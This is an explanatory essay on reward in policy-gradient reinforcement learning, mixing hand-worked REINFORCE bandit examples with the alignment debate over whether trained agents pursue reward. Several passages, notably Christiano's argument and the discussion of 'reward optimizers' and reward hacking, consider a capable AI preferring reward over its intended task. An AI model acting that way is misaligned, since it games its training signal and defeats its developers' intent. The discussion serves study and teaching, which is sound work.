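# Teaching what reward does in reinforcement learning with toy policy-gradient demonstrations

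## Two accounts of what reward does in training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts, other code scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training procedure uses the reward to change how the program will act next time. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to control robots, play Go and Atari games, and adjust language models based on people's ratings.

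The word "reward" suggests an animal that wants food and works to get it. Many students therefore conclude that a trained program also acts in order to get reward. This is the striving account. On the rival selection account, reward changes the program so that the computations that preceded it become more likely, whatever goal those computations serve. Very small examples, such as a choice between a few payoffs or a walk across a small grid, seem well suited to teaching the selection account because every number in them fits on a screen. How well they teach it depends on exactly where the two accounts disagree.

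### One agent and two levers

An agent can pull one of two levers. The left lever drops a token into a tray, and the right lever does nothing. The designer wants tokens, so the training program computes a reward of 1 whenever a token drops and 0 otherwise.

The agent's policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into probabilities of actions. Here the observation never varies, so the policy is a single probability, the chance of pulling left. A policy's parameters are the adjustable numbers that set these probabilities. The lever agent needs only one, while a large neural network has billions. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a whole game of Go or, for the lever agent, a single pull. The training program uses finished episodes to adjust the parameters. Once training stops, the agent can keep pulling levers with its parameters fixed (a frozen policy), without anyone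 computing reward.

The simplest method for changing the parameters is REINFORCE, a member of the family called policy-gradient methods. One step of it goes like this. The policy starts by giving left and right equal chances, and the program draws an action according to those chances, say left. A token drops. The program computes the reward, 1, and compares it with a baseline, a reference value that is often the recent average reward; after an even mix of pulls that average stands near 0.5. The reward beat the baseline, so the program moves the parameter a little in the direction that makes left more probable. Had the draw come up right, the reward of 0 would have fallen short of the baseline, and the program would have made right less probable, which with two levers comes to the same thing. Then it draws again. After enough pulls the agent chooses left nearly every time. (The formula behind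 the size of each move is short enough to work by hand.)

OpenAI's teaching page *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes the same idea for longer tasks, where training makes actions that lead to higher return more probable and other actions less probable. Return is the total reward over an episode.

Reward does its work here in the training program, after the action is over. The policy itself never takes it as an input. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the introductory chapter of the same material, writes the choice of an action as

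$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t),$$

which reads: draw the action at time t from the policy π, with parameters θ, given the state s of the world at that time. There is no reward to the right of the bar. The chapter's sample network likewise takes observations in at one end and puts actions out at the other, with no slot for a reward. In the worked code of OpenAI's *Extra Material*, reward turns up as a weight: the program multiplies the log-probability of each action by it when it calculates how to change the parameters.

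A designer can also include reward in the observations, for example by feeding the last reward back in as an extra input or by leaving the running score visible on the screen of a video game that the agent plays from pixels. Otherwise, the policy has no direct access to the reward. An agent with a camera on the tray would see the token, which is part of the world, but not the score that the training program assigns to it.

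### The case for saying that agents pursue reward

Textbooks encourage the striving account. *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes an agent that observes the state and the reward at each step and whose goal is to maximize its discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less. OpenAI also describes the agent as perceiving a reward signal, and remarks that because the policy is in effect the agent's brain, people often speak of the policy as "trying to maximize reward". This seems inconsistent with the formula above, which the same chapter gives in several versions. The two are consistent if "agent" means the policy together with the procedure that updates it, since that procedure uses reward. But a learner who has just met the words "agent" and "policy" will probably not notice that the claim is then about both the policy and the procedure, not the policy alone.

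The striving account is more than loose wording, though. The mathematical problem in reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, and policy-gradient training does search for it, because a REINFORCE update, averaged over random sampling, points in the direction that raises expected reward. The account also helps predict behavior. Someone who knows only that the left lever is rewarded and that training ran for a long time will predict "left" and be right, without inspecting the policy. For a large network, whose behavior nobody can simply read from its parameters, this may be the best forecast available without much effort.

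The argument for the striving account that most worries alignment researchers is about more capable systems. Paul Christiano made it in the comments under Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the essay that set out the selection account. If a system understands the world well, including where its reward comes from, a policy that picks whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task. Christiano would therefore usually expect training to favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Lukas Finnveden added that the gap between task and reward need not be large, because a system trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the rater will mark highest.

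Steven Byrnes answered that being "slightly better" may not be enough. Regularization, which many training methods use to constrain the parameters, can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. And if the task and the reward coincide in an agent's first examples, the agent might come to want either or both, and Byrnes thought it hard to predict which. The lever agent can't help settle this, because the dispute is about systems that understand something.

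### Turner's "cognition-updater"

Despite having written a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, Turner reports having believed that a trained policy tries to optimize reward. In the essay, Turner attributes this mistake at least partly to the word "reward" and proposes replacing it with "cognition-updater", which describes what reward does.

In the central example of Turner's essay, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the routines that were active at the time, such as spotting trash, grasping it, and dropping it in the can. Later the robot comes to understand that the button triggers these updates. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because past presses strengthened routines about trash and the robot was not having thoughts about the button that they could strengthen. Turner concludes that the robot's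 present choices do not aim at getting the button pressed.

Turner does describe a way in which the opposite could happen. If an agent already acts on the thought that something will be rewarding, and reward follows, then training strengthens that very thought, and the agent becomes more of a reward-seeker. Turner also expects generally intelligent agents to acquire some weaker, secondary interest in reward. The claim is that reward won't be their primary motive, and it is a forecast. (Turner later defended it against the evidence from language models in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*.)

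Turner gives two answers to the objection that agents selected for high reward must want high reward. The first is that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. Christiano found this weak evidence, because so much goes on in a human brain besides a search for policies with high reward. The second is that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. In the lever example, pulling left, the token and the reward occur together on every pull, so if the token is also the only red object in the room, training selects for getting red objects too. The second answer seems better, but if the updates cannot separate reward from what accompanies it, they also give no grounds for ruling out that agents want reward. Christiano's argument is about the cases where the two do separate.

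Turner later made two corrections to the essay that matter for teaching. In 2023 Turner added that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent does not plan with a learned model of its surroundings. Examples are REINFORCE and a widely used related method, PPO. In November 2022 Turner had withdrawn the original wording, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, because it is not true in general. The revised wording is that reward gives more weight to certain kinds of action in certain kinds of situation. The update rule is written in terms of action probabilities. Which computations inside a network strengthen to produce those probabilities depends on the network and on what it could already do. In the lever agent the probability and the computation are the same single number, so a learner who studies only levers cannot notice the difference.

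Some of this disagreement is probably about words. Chris van Merwijk, who had worked on an earlier paper about agents whose goals differ from their training objective, asked what is lost by calling reward an objective if everyone agrees that it affects behaviour only through the updates. Richard Ngo thought that fewer people had made the mistake than Turner supposed. Turner replied that people who call the point obvious then reason as if they had never heard it.

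### Dogs that never get a biscuit

Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) rewrites part of Turner's essay in plainer language, and Ringer admits to having held the mistaken view. It argues that ordinary reinforcement learning is closer to selectively breeding dogs than to training one with biscuits. In the biscuit explanation, which one might give to one's parents, a dog gets a biscuit for sitting on command and learns that sitting brings biscuits. Ringer holds that ordinary reinforcement learning does not work like this at all. In the breeding comparison, which Ringer calls rather gruesome, someone asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog has ever had a biscuit.

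Ringer also describes training from the model's point of view, pretending that the model is conscious. It wakes with no memories, takes some actions and falls unconscious. Then it wakes again, still without memories and slightly changed so that some actions are more likely, but nobody has given it anything.

The breeding picture corrects the biscuit picture very well, but it introduces its own errors. Breeding needs a population and discards the failures, whereas REINFORCE has a single policy and uses the record of which action that policy took to decide which way to move the parameter. A failure can be as useful as a success. For example, with the baseline at 0.5 and even chances, an unrewarded pull on the right lever moves the lever agent just as far towards left as a token from the left lever does. Some methods do resemble breeding. They run a batch of fixed policies, keep the best scorers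 and vary them at random, without using the record of actions that REINFORCE relies on.

Ringer also concludes too quickly that, because the model doesn't see the reward, a learned goal will obviously be something other than "get more reward". A student who never sees the marks can still work for them if they know that marks exist and what earns them, and a system could learn the same about reward from elsewhere. The essay leaves room for something close to this, since Ringer imagines a model with an internal goal that correlates highly with the overseer's reward and says that training would exert pressure towards such a model. A commenter also pointed out that one can give the model the reward value, though this isn't common practice.

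### Three claims inside "the agent maximizes reward"

Much of the disagreement above comes from conflating three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that training searches for policies that earn high reward. The second is that something inside the trained policy computes which action will bring reward. The third is that the policy would choose reward over the task if the two conflicted.

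Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In Turner's example, the task is eating pizza, and the test is whether the agent would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. The definition explicitly does not require the agent to represent reward internally or search for it.

For the lever agent, the claim about training is true, since the average reward rises as it trains. The claim about computation is false, because the policy is a single number that sets the chance of pulling left and can't contain a forecast of reward. The claim about choice is harder to judge. If we freeze the policy and rewire the box so that the left lever drops a token but earns no reward, while the right lever earns reward but drops no token, the agent keeps pulling left because nothing in its observations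 has changed. This doesn't show that it prefers tokens to reward, since it would keep pulling left even if the left lever did nothing. If we then resume training, given enough pulls of both levers, the agent switches to the right one and from then on picks reward without the token nearly every time. In this box it behaves as Turner's reward optimizer would, though it still has only one parameter and no forecast of reward. Whether the claim about choice holds depends on the word "reliably", that is, on what the agent does in situations where it has had no training, and the lever agent only ever meets one situation.

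A toy demonstration can therefore completely settle the claim about training. On the claim about computation, it can prove that a policy can learn to collect reward without containing any representation of reward. That is worth proving to a class that believes otherwise, but the designer made the policy too small to hold such a representation, so the result does not carry over to a network with room for one. Testing the claim about choice requires an agent that can observe the difference between the task and whatever accompanied it in training. A small grid with movable objects can make that difference observable, but it cannot reproduce Christiano's case, in which a system knows how its reward comes about.

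Toy agents are also awkward for this purpose because they try more or less everything. Turner grants that in some settings theorems guarantee a policy that is optimal for the reward. The essay's example is value iteration, a method that keeps a table with an estimate for every state and spreads the value of distant rewards back through it. If cocaine on the far side of the world were rewarding enough, the method would send you there to take it. Turner sets such theorems aside because real agents do not try everything. The lever agent, however, tries both levers over and over before it settles, so a teacher who uses it to argue that reward is not what agents pursue has picked a case in which training finds the highest reward very dependably.

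Students who watch the lever agent's one parameter increase may well stop believing that a policy must observe reward to learn from it. They may also conclude that no trained system could ever aim at reward, which the demonstration does not support. Teachers should evaluate every demonstration of this kind for the wrong beliefs it may add as well as those it removes.

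## The policy-gradient update worked by hand

After each pull, the training program moves the lever agent's parameter, and one short formula fixes how far. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for neural networks whose units choose their outputs partly at random. For any parameter θ of a policy π, the change is

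$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\,\frac{\partial \ln \pi(a)}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here α is the learning rate, a positive number that scales every step, R is the reward, b is the baseline and a is the action the agent took. The last factor is the rate at which the logarithm of that action's probability increases with θ. If it is positive, a larger θ makes the action more likely. Williams called this factor the characteristic eligibility, and the name REINFORCE abbreviates the formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility".

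The update uses the logarithm because the slope of ln π(a) is the slope of π(a) divided by π(a). Without this division, likely actions would have too much influence on the average update, because the agent takes them more often.

### Two levers with numbers

A bandit is a task with one situation and several actions, called arms after the arms of slot machines. Each arm has its own payoff, meaning the average reward that it yields. The lever box is a bandit with two arms. The usual policy for a bandit gives each arm k a parameter θ_k and turns the parameters into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

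$$\pi(k) = \frac{e^{\theta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

Every probability comes out positive and they add up to 1. Only the differences between parameters matter, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. (That is why a single parameter was enough for the lever agent: it stood for the difference between left and right.)

To get the update, take the logarithm of the probability of the arm a that the agent pulled:

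$$\ln \pi(a) = \theta_a - \ln \sum_j e^{\theta_j}.$$

As θ_k rises, the first term rises at rate 1 if k is the arm that the agent pulled, and otherwise not at all. The sum inside the second term makes that term rise at rate π(k). So the formula becomes

$$\Delta\theta_k = \alpha\,(R-b)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[k=a]-\pi(k)\big),$$

where the bracketed 1 equals 1 for the pulled arm and 0 for every other arm.

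Let both levers start with a parameter of 0 and hence a probability of 0.50, and set the learning rate to 1 and the baseline to 0. The agent pulls left and the reward is 1. Left's parameter rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and right's changes by 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The gap between them is now 1, and the softmax turns a gap of 1 into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. After a second rewarded pull on the left, each parameter moves by only 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and the probability of left reaches 0.82. A third takes it to 0.87. The reward was the same each time, but its effect shrank because left was already likely. (A teacher who runs the one-parameter version with the same learning rate will see 0.62 after the first pull, since only one number moves instead of two.)

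After two pulls, the policy's two parameters are 0.77 and −0.77. A softmax policy trained with REINFORCE stores preferences between actions, and their size has no meaning in units of reward. If the agent keeps pulling left and receiving a reward of 1, left's parameter passes 2.5 within about a hundred pulls, although the reward never exceeds 1. Other methods, such as Q-learning, do estimate reward. Q-learning learns a forecast of future reward for every action and picks the action with the highest forecast.

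### Why the baseline drops out on average

With a baseline of 0, an unrewarded pull leaves the parameters unchanged, because R − b is 0. Williams pointed out that linear reward-inaction, an older learning rule that also behaves this way, is a special case of REINFORCE. With a baseline of 0.5, an unrewarded pull of the right lever lowers the right lever's parameter by 0.25 and raises the left's by 0.25, which increases the probability of choosing left to 0.62.

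The baseline plainly alters what happens after a single pull. Averaged over the policy's own random choices, though, it has no effect. The reason is that the last factor of the update averages to zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\big(\mathbf{1}[k=a]-\pi(k)\big) = \pi(k)-\pi(k) = 0.$$

An agent that chooses an arm with probability 0.3 picks it in three pulls out of ten on average, and the factor for those pulls is 0.7. In the other seven, the factor is −0.3. Weighted by how often they occur, the two contribute 0.21 and −0.21, so the average factor is zero. This is true for any policy, softmax or not, because probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others. Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward, or adding a constant to every reward, therefore leaves the average update unchanged, because the constant is multiplied by an average of zero.

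Williams required that the baseline not depend on the action the agent has just taken. A running average of rewards meets this condition as long as it excludes the current reward, which is easy to include by mistake when coding a classroom demonstration.

The average update can hide large differences between individual updates. Suppose the better lever gives a reward of 11 and the worse one 10, instead of 1 and 0. The average update is still +0.25 for the better lever. But if the baseline is 0 and the agent pulls the worse lever first, that lever's parameter ends up 10 above the other's, and the probability of choosing the better lever falls to about 1 in 22,000. The average is correct only because the agent was equally likely to pull the better lever first, which would have overshot in the other direction.

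Stanford CS 224R's *Policy Gradients*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, has a livelier example, in which a simulated humanoid's reward is its forward velocity. In one batch of attempts, it falls forwards, stumbles forwards, walks and runs. All of these earn positive reward, so without a baseline the update encourages falling as well as running. Subtracting the average reward turns the below-average attempts into negative examples. The slides recommend the average as "a pretty good baseline" and summarize the method as doing more of the good stuff and less of the bad stuff. That summary leaves out the baseline. If the baseline is 2, an arm that earns a reward of 1 becomes less likely to be chosen, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a reward as a treat.

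### The average update

Write r_k for the payoff of arm k and r̄ for the mean payoff under the current policy, that is, each arm's payoff weighted by its probability. Since the baseline drops out, the average change in θ_k is

$$\alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\,r_a\big(\mathbf{1}[k=a]-\pi(k)\big)=\alpha\,\pi(k)\,(r_k-\bar r).$$

The average change is therefore the learning rate times the arm's probability times its advantage, which is its payoff minus the mean payoff. Williams proved a general version of this result. For any policy of this type, if all parameters share one learning rate, the average REINFORCE update equals that learning rate times the gradient of expected reward. The gradient is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Training searches for reward in the sense that its average update points in this direction, but a single update can go the wrong way, as the levers that pay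 10 and 11 show.

Suppose a policy chooses among three arms, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B each give a reward of 1 and C gives 0, so the mean reward is 0.8.

| Arm | Probability | Payoff | Payoff minus mean | Average change, in units of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

A and B are equally good, but A's parameter rises more. One averaged update at learning rate 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16, which raises A from 1.67 times as likely as B to 1.73 times. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, explains in a 2026 post on a toy model of reinforcement learning that the two arms have the same advantage, but the more likely one gets the larger update, which makes it even more likely.

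### What happens in the long run

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, worked out where this leads. Their setting is slightly more general than a bandit. A policy is a mixture of several component policies, and on each occasion it acts as component i with probability w_i. Training adjusts only these weights, through a softmax, and leaves the components themselves alone. An arm is the simplest possible component ("always pull A"). A component's payoff r_i is its expected reward on the training tasks. The analysis uses the exact average update in infinitely small steps and assumes that the payoffs are not all equal. Their Proposition 2.1 has two parts:

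- **Concentration.** The weight of every component whose payoff falls short of the best shrinks towards zero.
- **Amplification.** If two components tie for the best payoff and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps rising.

They credit concentration to earlier work, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), and believe amplification to be new.

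Geodesic gives a short proof of amplification. The logarithm of the ratio between two weights is just the difference between their parameters. For two components tied at the best payoff r*, the average update changes this difference at the rate

$$(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar r).$$

If component i starts ahead, the first bracket is positive. The second is positive as long as some worse component has any weight, and a softmax never sets a weight to exactly zero. So the lead grows, which keeps the first bracket positive. The second bracket also explains the assumption of unequal rewards. If every arm gave the same reward, the average update would be zero and no arm would gain on another except by chance in sampling.

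The proof by Barzdukas and colleagues is longer, but it yields actual numbers. They follow the quantity v_i = e^(−θ_i), which falls as a component gains weight and which changes at the rate

$$\dot v_i = -\frac{r_i-\bar r}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_j e^{\theta_j}.$$

The numerator no longer contains the component's own weight, so v changes at the same rate for two equally good components and the distance between them stays constant. A worse component moves away from the best ones, and most of the proof shows that this distance grows without limit. For arms A, B and C, we can choose starting parameters that make v equal to 2, 3.33 and 5. The distance between A and B stays at 1.33, and solving the equations gives the following path, where one unit of time is roughly one averaged update at learning rate 1.

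| Time | A | B | C | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.7 |
| about 13 | 0.667 | 0.286 | 0.047 | 2.3 |
| about 60 | 0.777 | 0.212 | 0.011 | 3.7 |
| about 1,400 | 0.934 | 0.065 | 0.0004 | 14.3 |

No option has a higher reward than B, but B still becomes rare. Most of its decline happens after C has almost disappeared, when average reward has nearly stopped rising and a learning curve would look flat.

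Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether the more common of two tied components takes over completely or the ratio levels off. The table of average changes suggests that, in this idealized setting, the most common of the best components takes everything, or shares it if several start exactly level. The changes always add up to zero, so the sum of all the parameters stays fixed. If the parameters of the worse components sink without limit, the parameter of some best component must climb without limit, which means that its v falls to zero. Since the distances between tied components are constant, only the one that started with the most weight can have its v reach zero.

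This bears on the dispute between the striving and selection accounts. Suppose one component pursues tokens, another pursues reward, and both collect the same reward in training. The average update depends only on their payoffs and weights, so whichever component was more common at the start increases its lead over the other, whatever it aims at. Geodesic draws the same conclusion about "cognitive patterns" that earn equal reward for different motives. Byrnes thought it hard to predict which motive an agent would acquire when task and reward coincide. In this model, that depends entirely on the starting weights, which cannot be inferred from the reward.

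Christiano's argument concerned a different case, in which the reward-seeking policy scores a little higher. Concentration supports the argument in that case, since the component with the highest payoff eventually wins if it starts with some weight, though this can take many iterations. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) discusses three arms that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and start at probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The mean payoff is 0.149, so the best arm's parameter rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.851, or about 0.009, while the second-best arm's rises at 0.05 × 0.751, or about 0.038. The second-best arm gains more than four times as fast because it starts with a higher probability. From this start, ordinary policy gradient needed over 7,000 iterations to escape from the suboptimal choice.

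Real training draws samples instead of using exact averages. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the sampled method also converges to the best arm when one arm is uniquely best and the learning rate is small enough. The expected shortfall in reward after t steps is at most a constant divided by t, though the constant can be very large after a bad start. A guarantee about the limit therefore says little about an agent whose training stopped at some finite point, as all training does. (The next step for a teacher is to run the samples and watch how much the outcomes scatter.)

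### Is it "selection"?

So far the word has held up well. Arms that pay above average spread and the others dwindle, much as fit and unfit types do in a population. Evolutionary theory has an equation for this, the replicator equation, and Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, set it beside the policy gradient. If w_k is the share of type k in a population and r_k its fitness, the share changes at the rate

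$$\dot w_k = w_k\,(r_k-\bar r).$$

The right-hand side of the replicator equation is exactly the average policy-gradient update, and for A, B and C it gives the same +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. The replicator equation adds these numbers to the shares. A's share of 0.5 grows by 0.10 and B's share of 0.3 grows by 0.06, so both grow by a fifth. Their ratio therefore stays at five to three, and the population ends up as 62.5% A and 37.5% B. The policy gradient instead adds the numbers to the parameters, which sit in the exponents of the softmax. The probabilities of A and B then grow at initial rates of 0.032 and 0.007, or about 6% and 2% of their starting values. Hennes and colleagues trace the discrepancy to an additional factor of the action's own probability. To a biologist, this would look like selection in a population where being common is itself an advantage.

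The additional factor also makes rare actions slow to recover. Hennes and colleagues were interested in games, where an action that was useless against an opponent's old strategy may become the best reply to a new one. By then its probability is tiny, and so are its updates. They fix this by changing one line of code to skip the softmax when calculating the gradient. Barzdukas and colleagues also get the replicator equation, but they use the natural gradient, which measures a step's size by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the parameters do. Each component's parameter then grows at a rate equal to its payoff, so the parameters of components with equal payoffs grow at the same rate.

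When the program learns from samples, keeping the ratio fixed means that each of a rare arm's few pulls must count for more, so that its parameter moves as fast on average as a common arm's. An arm with probability 0.01 needs steps a hundred times as large as its advantage alone would call for. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out in the ordinary softmax update but remains in the replicator version, whose updates are noisier as a result. The ordinary update thus favours common actions because it treats every pull alike. Geodesic cautions that the exact behaviour depends on the softmax, and a different way of turning parameters into probabilities could make the effect stronger or weaker.

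### Where the analogy breaks down

The lack of a population, which already weakened the comparison with dog breeding, matters less than it sounds in bandits, because the probabilities of a single policy behave much like shares of a population. However, no arm goes extinct in the biological sense. When arm C is down to 1%, it is still part of the policy, and if its payoff later rose above the others', its probability could grow again without a new mutation.

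The changes also differ from mutations, which occur without regard to whether they will help and are then sorted by selection. In REINFORCE the randomness is in the choice of action. Once the action and its reward are known, the program computes a separate direction and size of change for every parameter, so one pull can adjust a billion parameters at once. In the networks that Williams studied, all units receive the same reward number, and the change to each weight combines that number with the weight's own eligibility.

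The analogy fails most seriously when actions and situations share parameters. Suppose the lever agent can now see a lamp and a fan, each on or off. It has one weight for each, and its probability of pulling left is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum of the weights of the devices that are on. Williams's rule changes the weight of each device that is on by α(R − b)(y − p), where y is 1 for a left pull. Both weights start at 0, the learning rate α is 1 and the baseline b is 0. With the lamp and fan both on, the agent pulls left and earns a reward R of 1. Each weight rises to 0.5, and the probability of pulling left in this situation rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The probability of pulling left with the lamp alone also rises, from 0.50 to 0.62, although the agent has never faced that situation and so has tried no actions there to select from. If each situation had its own parameters, the probability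 for the lamp alone would have stayed at 0.50.

Sharing also lets training build new computations. Suppose left is rewarded when exactly one of the lamp and the fan is on, and right is rewarded otherwise. No choice of the two weights can express this rule, even with a constant added to the sum. If the weights and constant make left likely for the lamp alone and for the fan alone, but unlikely when both are off, they make left even more likely when both are on. A network with a few intermediate units can express the rule. Williams showed how to combine REINFORCE with backpropagation, the standard procedure for passing derivatives back through a network, so the reward also adjusts the weights leading into the intermediate units. These weights start out random, and perhaps no unit responds specifically to "both on". After training, one may do so. Training would then have built a new computation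 through many small changes, without selecting it from a list.

Training can be described as selecting the right rule from a list. With four situations and two levers there are sixteen possible fixed rules, and in any one situation an agent that pulls at random behaves like a random draw from the sixteen. This describes the agent's behaviour correctly and is useful for some purposes. But the untrained network doesn't hold sixteen rules in any form that it could run, and the number of possible rules doubles with each new situation. Proposition 2.1 requires components that exist beforehand and stay fixed while their weights change. Barzdukas and colleagues say this condition may hold "under certain circumstances", and they had to train language models specially to approximate it.

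Shared parameters also weaken the guarantees. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the convergence proof to bandits whose arms share parameters through a table of features, but only under additional assumptions. Mei and Osband construct a case in which sharing parameters across situations can keep their own improved method from reaching the best policy. But the same method, using a small shared network on an image-recognition task, recovered from bad starts faster than ordinary policy gradient, so they regard the counterexample as a limit of the theory rather than a practical obstacle.

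A learner taught only "selection" would get some predictions about bandits wrong, such as expecting two equally rewarded habits to keep their shares. A more serious mistake would be to conclude that a network that starts without any computation aimed at reward can never acquire one, which would make the striving account look impossible for that network. Turner's description of how an agent might become a reward-seeker is easy to misread this way, because in it reward strengthens a thought about reward that the agent already acts on. Gradient updates can also build a forecast of reward piece by piece, if the pieces raise expected reward along the way. Whether this happens depends on the network and the task, and can't be determined from the formula or a bandit. A teacher can reasonably say "selection" while the class is working with arms, but should switch to "reshaping" once the policy is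 a network.

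## Bandit demonstrations of persistence and early luck

The formulas so far describe average updates, but a class that runs the lever box on a laptop watches one run at a time. The simplest experiment is to train an agent and then take the reward away. Whether the agent keeps pulling the left lever depends almost entirely on the training program, whereas on the striving account it should stop, because it was pulling the lever to get reward.

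### Taking the reward away

Give the lever agent its two-parameter softmax policy and set the parameters to 1.1 and −1.1, which makes it pull left with probability 0.9. (Starting from even chances, about ten rewarded left pulls would get it there.) With a learning rate of 0.5, the easiest quantity to follow is the log-odds of pulling left. This is left's parameter minus right's, and it starts at 2.2. Each pull changes it by

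$$(R-b)(y-p),$$

where p is again the probability of pulling left, and y is 1 for a left pull and 0 for a right pull. Now set R to 0 for both levers.

If the policy is frozen, the agent pulls left with probability 0.9 on the first unrewarded pull and on the thousandth. This is as trivial as the frozen agent's behaviour in the rewired lever box. A policy that contained a detailed forecast of reward would also keep pulling left if it could not observe that the reward had stopped. So the run is not evidence of what the agent was aiming at, although it is tempting to present it that way.

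If learning stays on and the program uses no baseline, zero reward makes every update exactly zero. The agent therefore behaves as if it were frozen, although many students will expect the habit to fade once the rewards stop. Another possible explanation is that the habit has become too strong to break. An instructor can test this by letting the right lever pay 1 while the left still pays nothing. Left pulls still change nothing, but each right pull now lowers the log-odds of pulling left, first by 0.9, then by 0.79, then by 0.63. Three right pulls, which take about 17 pulls in total on average, bring the probability of pulling left below one half. The habit was therefore easy to change, and it persisted earlier because zero reward without a baseline produced no updates.

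The same thing can happen by accident. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in repeated auctions where bids below 5 lost. A policy that lost every auction won and spent nothing, so its return was zero. The agents started with bids around 10, well inside the winning region. At one learning rate, all three REINFORCE runs without a baseline improved briefly, then slid into losing bids and stayed there. The reward was still available, but the policy almost never sampled it, and without winning samples it had no signal to move back toward higher bids. An agent striving for reward would presumably have tried a higher bid. Limiting the size of each update kept the reward high in all three runs at every setting tested, which suggests that overshooting was a large part of the problem.

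With a baseline the story changes again. Suppose the baseline stays at 1 after the reward stops, so that every pull falls short by 1. A student who thinks of this as disappointment will predict that the agent gradually gives up on the left lever. A left pull does lower the log-odds, by 0.1. But one pull in ten goes to the right lever, which also falls short, and that raises the log-odds by 0.9. Nine falls of 0.1 cancel one rise of 0.9, so the average change is zero. (The program would make the same updates if it had no baseline and punished every pull with a reward of −1. Punishing both levers equally does not, on average, push the agent off either.)

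Single runs wander, however. The probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to log-odds of 0, 2.2 and 4.6, so the starting probability of 0.9 is about halfway between the other two in log-odds. A run is therefore roughly as likely to reach 0.99 first as to fall to 0.5 first, and in about half the runs the left habit becomes much stronger without any reward. The policy changes most slowly when one lever is nearly certain to be chosen, so long runs spend most of their time close to one extreme or the other.

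Averaged over many runs, the probability of pulling left falls from 0.900 to about 0.897 after a single pull, even though the log-odds do not drift in either direction. A probability of 0.9 has much more room to fall than to rise, so changes in the log-odds that average to zero still lower the average probability. The resulting curve looks like extinction, the systematic loss of a learned behaviour after its reward stops, so anyone repeating this should plot the log-odds as well as the probability.

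A fixed baseline is also unusual. If the baseline is a running average that moves a tenth of the way toward each new reward, it falls from 1 to below 0.01 in 44 unrewarded pulls, and the wandering fades as the baseline falls. A typical run then ends with the agent pulling left between 82% and 95% of the time. Kumar and colleagues describe something similar in the auctions, where a learned baseline can produce updates from zero returns, but these updates may fluctuate or cancel without leading the policy back to winning bids.

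Programs that compare several attempts with one another behave differently from both. They draw a group of attempts and use the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one, called a leave-one-out baseline. Once all rewards are zero, each attempt's reward equals its baseline and the updates stop immediately. *CS224R Final Report*, a student project on training language models, had this problem when every attempt in a group was wrong, and fixed it by giving partial credit. The class can get the same "flatline" by setting both levers' rewards to 0 or both to 1.

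None of the runs so far has shown systematic unlearning, but two common changes to the program produce something that looks like it. The first is a bonus for randomness, which many policy-gradient programs add in proportion to the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. With no reward to oppose it, the bonus moves the policy towards uniform choice. At a bonus weight of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.5, about a hundred average updates reduce the probability of pulling left from 0.9 to 0.6.

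The habit depended on the difference between the two payoffs, so it fades once that difference is gone, which can look like the agent losing interest. In a control run where both levers pay 1 on every pull, the average drift towards uniform choice is exactly the same, even though the agent is getting more reward than before. The bonus also acts during training, where it stops the policy from committing completely to one lever. The policy settles where the log-odds equal the difference in payoff divided by the bonus weight, so with a difference of 1 and a weight of 0.5 it chooses the better lever with probability 0.88. Mei and Osband call this a biased optimum.

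Q-learning, which acts on forecasts of reward, does show extinction. With one situation and a learning rate of 0.1, each pull moves the forecast for the pulled lever a tenth of the way towards the reward received. If the left lever's forecast starts at 1 and the right's at 0.2, and all reward then stops, the left's forecast falls to 0.206 after 15 pulls and 0.185 after 16, so the agent switches to the right lever. One pull there lowers the right's forecast to 0.18, and the agent switches back. From then on it alternates while both forecasts shrink towards zero.

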